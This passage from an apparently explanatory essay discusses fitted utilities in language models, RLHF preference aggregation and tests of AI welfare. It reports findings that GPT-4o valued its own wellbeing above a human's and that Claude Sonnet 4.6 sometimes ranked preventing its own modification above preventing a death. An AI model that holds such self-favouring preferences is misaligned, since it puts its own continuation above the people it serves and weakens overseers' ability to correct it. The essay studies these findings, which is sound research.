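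The Thurstonian formula does not guarantee such agreement, so the agreement is evidence that the utilities of the most capable models approximate vNM utilities. It is the paper's strongest evidence for a cardinal scale. The agreement is still only approximate, and a correlation across models shows that the error falls with capability but does not show that it becomes negligible.

The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than chance on a small model, but on a large one it came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. A mentalist would welcome this result because it suggests that the ranking exists inside the model as well as in its answers. But a model can contain information that it doesn't use. To show that the activity produces the choices, researchers would have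 to change the activity and see whether the choices change too.

In the other experiment, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The ranking therefore predicts more than choices between "A" and "B", but a model that names a painting is still only stating what it would do.

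### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most widely discussed results concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked the models about outcomes in which different numbers of people from various countries were saved from terminal illness. For each country they fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of people. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. They report that GPT-4o was willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also report that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

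The logarithm can turn a moderate preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose that *a* is 0.5 for American lives and that saving one Japanese person has a utility 1.15 higher than saving one American. Saving *N* Americans makes up the gap when 0.5 ln *N* = 1.15, so *N* is about 10. If every variance is ½, the model picks the Japanese person over one American 87 percent of the time. If it did so 72 percent of the time, the gap would be half as large and the rate would be only about 3 to 1. A modest error in the fitted utilities therefore produces a large error in the number of lives.

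A critic who reran the experiment soon after publication objected that the question does not describe a trade. The model chooses which of two states of the world it would prefer, but it isn't told that anyone dies if it picks the other option, so it could treat the options as two pieces of news. With the original wording, the critic got a rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When the prompt also stated who would die under each option, the rate fell to 1.7. The rate for Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

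A co-author replied that the model was meant to compare news items against an assumed background, so the new wording described different outcomes, which could reasonably have different utilities. He also reported that the rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering, and he agreed that the models have no single utility function. Mazeika and colleagues later listed the assumed background as a limitation. If a model's background already includes a cure for cancer, for instance, the model might assign little utility to the news that someone has found one.

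This reply defends the utilities but weakens the claim about lives. If the model was evaluating news, its answers might reflect what a rescue in Japan suggests about the rest of the world, so we can't infer that it would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person. The claim about selfishness has a similar weakness. The critic found that a smaller version of GPT-4o valued extra years of healthy life for "you" much more than the same years for "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". The smaller model may have been answering as a person would, in which case it wasn't favoring an AI system.

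### The same questions in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results held when they changed the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered the spelling and punctuation, and inserted the questions into long records of software work. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout, but none of these changes gave the model a reason to answer differently.

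In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes in five settings: while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The models could reason briefly before answering. The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs of 50 outcomes 20 times in each setting, which gave 122,500 choices for each model.

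The broad order hardly changed. On average, the rankings from two settings had a correlation of 0.96, partly because no setting made a model prefer nuclear war to a small debt. The finer order and the sizes of the gaps were much less stable:

| Model | Outcomes whose rank changed significantly between at least two settings | Typical change in the ratio of two utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 times |
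| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 times |

To calculate the last column, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another in each setting. They compared the largest of the five ratios with the smallest and took the median over all pairs of outcomes. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing the AI from modifying itself ranked above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none in the other three settings.

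The researchers call these ratios exchange rates and conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double between settings. This assumes that utility is proportional to money, so that if saving a life has twice the utility of receiving $1 million, it is worth $2 million. The curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted suggest that utility is not proportional to money. Some of the change is also bound to be noise, because the largest of five imperfect measurements would exceed the smallest even if the true value were the same in every setting. But noise would not easily explain the significant changes in rank. In a separate test, where the models ranked countries on traits such as having "better vibes", changing the task had a significant effect in 37 percent of comparisons for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with only 10 percent for rewording the question.

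A defender of stable utilities might reply that a model writing a Reddit post is predicting what a Reddit user would choose, and that its own preferences haven't changed, just as an actor's don't when she plays a miser and then a saint. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. But a model with no task may also be guessing what the user expects. Its answers with no task were further from the rest than those in any other setting except Reddit, so we have little reason to treat them as the model's own.

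We could instead describe the options more finely, as we did for the polite dinner guest, and say that the model has separate preferences about outcomes in an essay and outcomes in a post. But that helps only if it predicts the model's choices in a new task.

We also don't know how well any of these answers predict actions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares a questionnaire about values with decisions in short scenarios, using five wordings of each prompt. The questionnaire scores varied by 9.3 percent between wordings, and the decisions by only 2.5 percent. Decisions therefore seem to be steadier evidence than self-description, but a decision in a written scenario still differs from one with consequences. An AI agent that controlled a hospital's budget would have far more information to consider than two sentences labelled "A" and "B".

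### Learning a reward from human comparisons

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They had another language model play six American citizens for each question, and trained a small model to match the share of these simulated citizens who chose each outcome. The small model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Because the training target was only the share who preferred each outcome, it didn't include how much the outcome mattered to any of them.

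The usual way of training chatbots has the same feature. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward score *r* to the comparisons. They then adjust the chatbot so that it gives answers with higher scores. To fit the scores they normally use the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles Thurstone's but uses a slightly different curve:

P(A over B) = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

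Dividing the probability of choosing A by the probability of choosing B gives the odds, and taking the logarithm leaves a simple difference:

ln(odds of A over B) = *r*(A) − *r*(B)

If A is chosen in three comparisons out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. If one person made all the comparisons, the difference reflects how reliably she chooses A. If many people made them, it also reflects how many of them favour A, and a single score cannot separate the two.

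Suppose that 60 percent of users would gain 1 unit of wellbeing from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 40 percent would gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. The units are the same for everyone, so they can be added across people. If everyone chooses the answer that is better for them, 60 percent choose A. The odds of choosing A are then 1.5, so A gets a reward about 0.41 higher than B, and training favours A. But for every hundred users, A would produce 60 units of wellbeing and B would produce 400.

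Inconsistency can change the result. Suppose that each person's own choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that we can vary how sharply they respond to a difference in wellbeing:

| How often someone who would gain 1 unit from A chooses it | Share of all choices that favour A | Answer with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 60% | A |
| 99.3% of the time | 59.6% | A |
| 73.1% of the time | 43.9% | B |

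In the last row, people with little at stake often pick the wrong answer, while people with 10 units at stake almost never do. This difference in error rates reflects how strongly people prefer an answer, which we couldn't learn from their choices if they never made mistakes. This is the coffee drinker's problem again, but here it affects which answer the chatbot learns to give. Error rates are also an unreliable guide to strength of preference, because people may choose carelessly for reasons unrelated to how much they would gain.

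### Voting without knowing it

With more than two answers, the fitted rewards depend on which ones people compare. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard reward training combines different people's preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer a point each time a person ranks it above another answer.

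Suppose that the 60 percent rank A first, B second and a third answer, C, last, while the 40 percent rank B first, C second and A last. For every hundred people, the points are:

| Answer | Points against A | Points against B | Points against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

B now gets the highest reward, although most people still prefer A to B and nobody ranks C first. This happens because, when people compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by Borda count.

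In this example the rule happens to pick the answer that does more good, without measuring how much good each answer does. If the 60 percent falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 80 and A would win. Siththaranjan and his co-authors point out that people who supply comparisons can have an incentive to misreport them like this. They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of one, so that developers can at least see where a single score hides disagreement.

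In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied how much wellbeing a developer might lose by relying on comparisons. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any system could achieve to the average utility the trained system achieves. In the example with two answers, B gives an average of 4 units and A gives 0.6, so a system that always gave answer A would fall short by a factor of nearly 7.

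They assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, where *β* measures how sharply those choices respond to utility. Even the best method has a worst-case distortion that grows in proportion to *β*, so the guarantee gets weaker as people become more consistent. Standard reward training has at least about twice the worst-case distortion of the best method. Its distortion can be much higher when developers also require the chatbot to stay close to its original behaviour, as they usually do.

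*Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, a 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum, proves that no method that uses only ordinal comparisons can reliably identify the model people would most prefer. Correcting a factual error in one answer may matter far more than polishing the style of another, but ordinal comparisons count each as one preference. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay for the better answer, collected 25,000 such judgements, and found that training on them improved the results.

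Money gives everyone's judgements a common unit, but Pigou thought it measured desire, not satisfaction. If a rich user would pay $5 for a better joke and a poor user would pay $1 for correct medical advice, adding up the payments favours the joke. Cardinal feedback is more informative than only a comparison, but developers still have to decide whether a dollar means the same thing for everyone.

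### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton object to the whole approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They criticise what they call the preferentist assumptions that preferences adequately represent what people value, that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and that an AI system is safe and beneficial when it satisfies the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. They argue that a utility function leaves out the reasons behind a preference and cannot represent values that a person cannot compare. They also deny that rationality requires people or machines to maximise expected utility.

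They propose that developers align AI systems with standards appropriate to the systems' roles, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. A good tutor does not simply give the answer a pupil would prefer at the moment, and a good assistant may refuse a request that would harm somebody else. On this view, a user's comparison between two answers is evidence about whether the system is doing its job well, not a measurement of the quantity it should maximise.

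Preferentists can reply that the pupil also prefers to pass her exam, so a theory that uses her informed preferences can explain why the tutor should withhold the answer. They can add that if the affected people negotiate the standards, they still seem to accept or reject proposals based on their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors can answer that negotiators give reasons and can change one another's minds, whereas a reward score is only a tally of their votes.

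That difference is important, but it doesn't resolve the case with 60 and 40 percent. Any standard for a tutor or an assistant must still imply something about whether to give a small benefit to many people or a large one to fewer. The negotiators don't have to write down a utility function to settle this, but they need some idea of how much each group stands to gain to settle it sensibly.

### Choices as evidence of an AI system's welfare

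If an AI system could be well or badly off, we might hope to find out from its choices. Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues tried a version of this in 2024. They asked language models to win points in a game and told them that some moves would bring them pain or pleasure. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports that one set of prompts gave the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 and another described it in words. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough.

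*Beyond Mimicry* extends the method to trade-offs that would matter only to an AI system. It sorts the models' behaviour into four patterns: adaptive, threshold-based, weak trade-off and no trade-off. Coherent preferences were rare, so the paper concludes that there is limited evidence that current systems have a unified set of preferences.

Also in 2025, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared models' stated preferences with their behavior in a virtual environment, where they could move around and choose what to talk about. In some models, the stated preferences and behavior matched well. But the models' answers to a questionnaire about their wellbeing changed when the researchers reworded the prompts, and Tagliabue and Dung were still unsure whether they had measured welfare. In April 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a test of a newer model. According to Trhlik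 and colleagues, the model's choices in a scenario about welfare shifted substantially depending on who asked and how.

If a later model passed all these tests, consistently giving up points to avoid stated pain in every setting, it would have a utility function on which pain ranked low. Someone who thinks that wellbeing consists in satisfied preferences, and who counts this pattern as a preference, could conclude that the model was better off without the pain, whether or not it felt anything. A hedonist could not conclude this, because the word "pain" in a prompt need not cause any pain. Models learn from a great deal of writing by people who avoid pain, which would be enough to explain the choice.

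The same explanation applies to a model's reports. We trust a person's report of pain partly because her nervous system is like ours and she did not learn to report pain only by reading about it. Neither reason applies to a language model, and its developers may also have trained it to describe itself in a particular way. A choice that we would not have predicted from the training text or the developers' instructions would be better evidence, especially if researchers could trace it to an internal state that works as pain does in animals. Concluding that the model feels pain would still require a theory of which internal states are felt.

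Incoherent choices do not show that a system feels nothing, either. Most people in the cold-water experiment chose the trial that contained more pain, and the man with the two toasters was indifferent to a shock that hurt him every time. A newborn baby can be in pain without having a ranking of lotteries.
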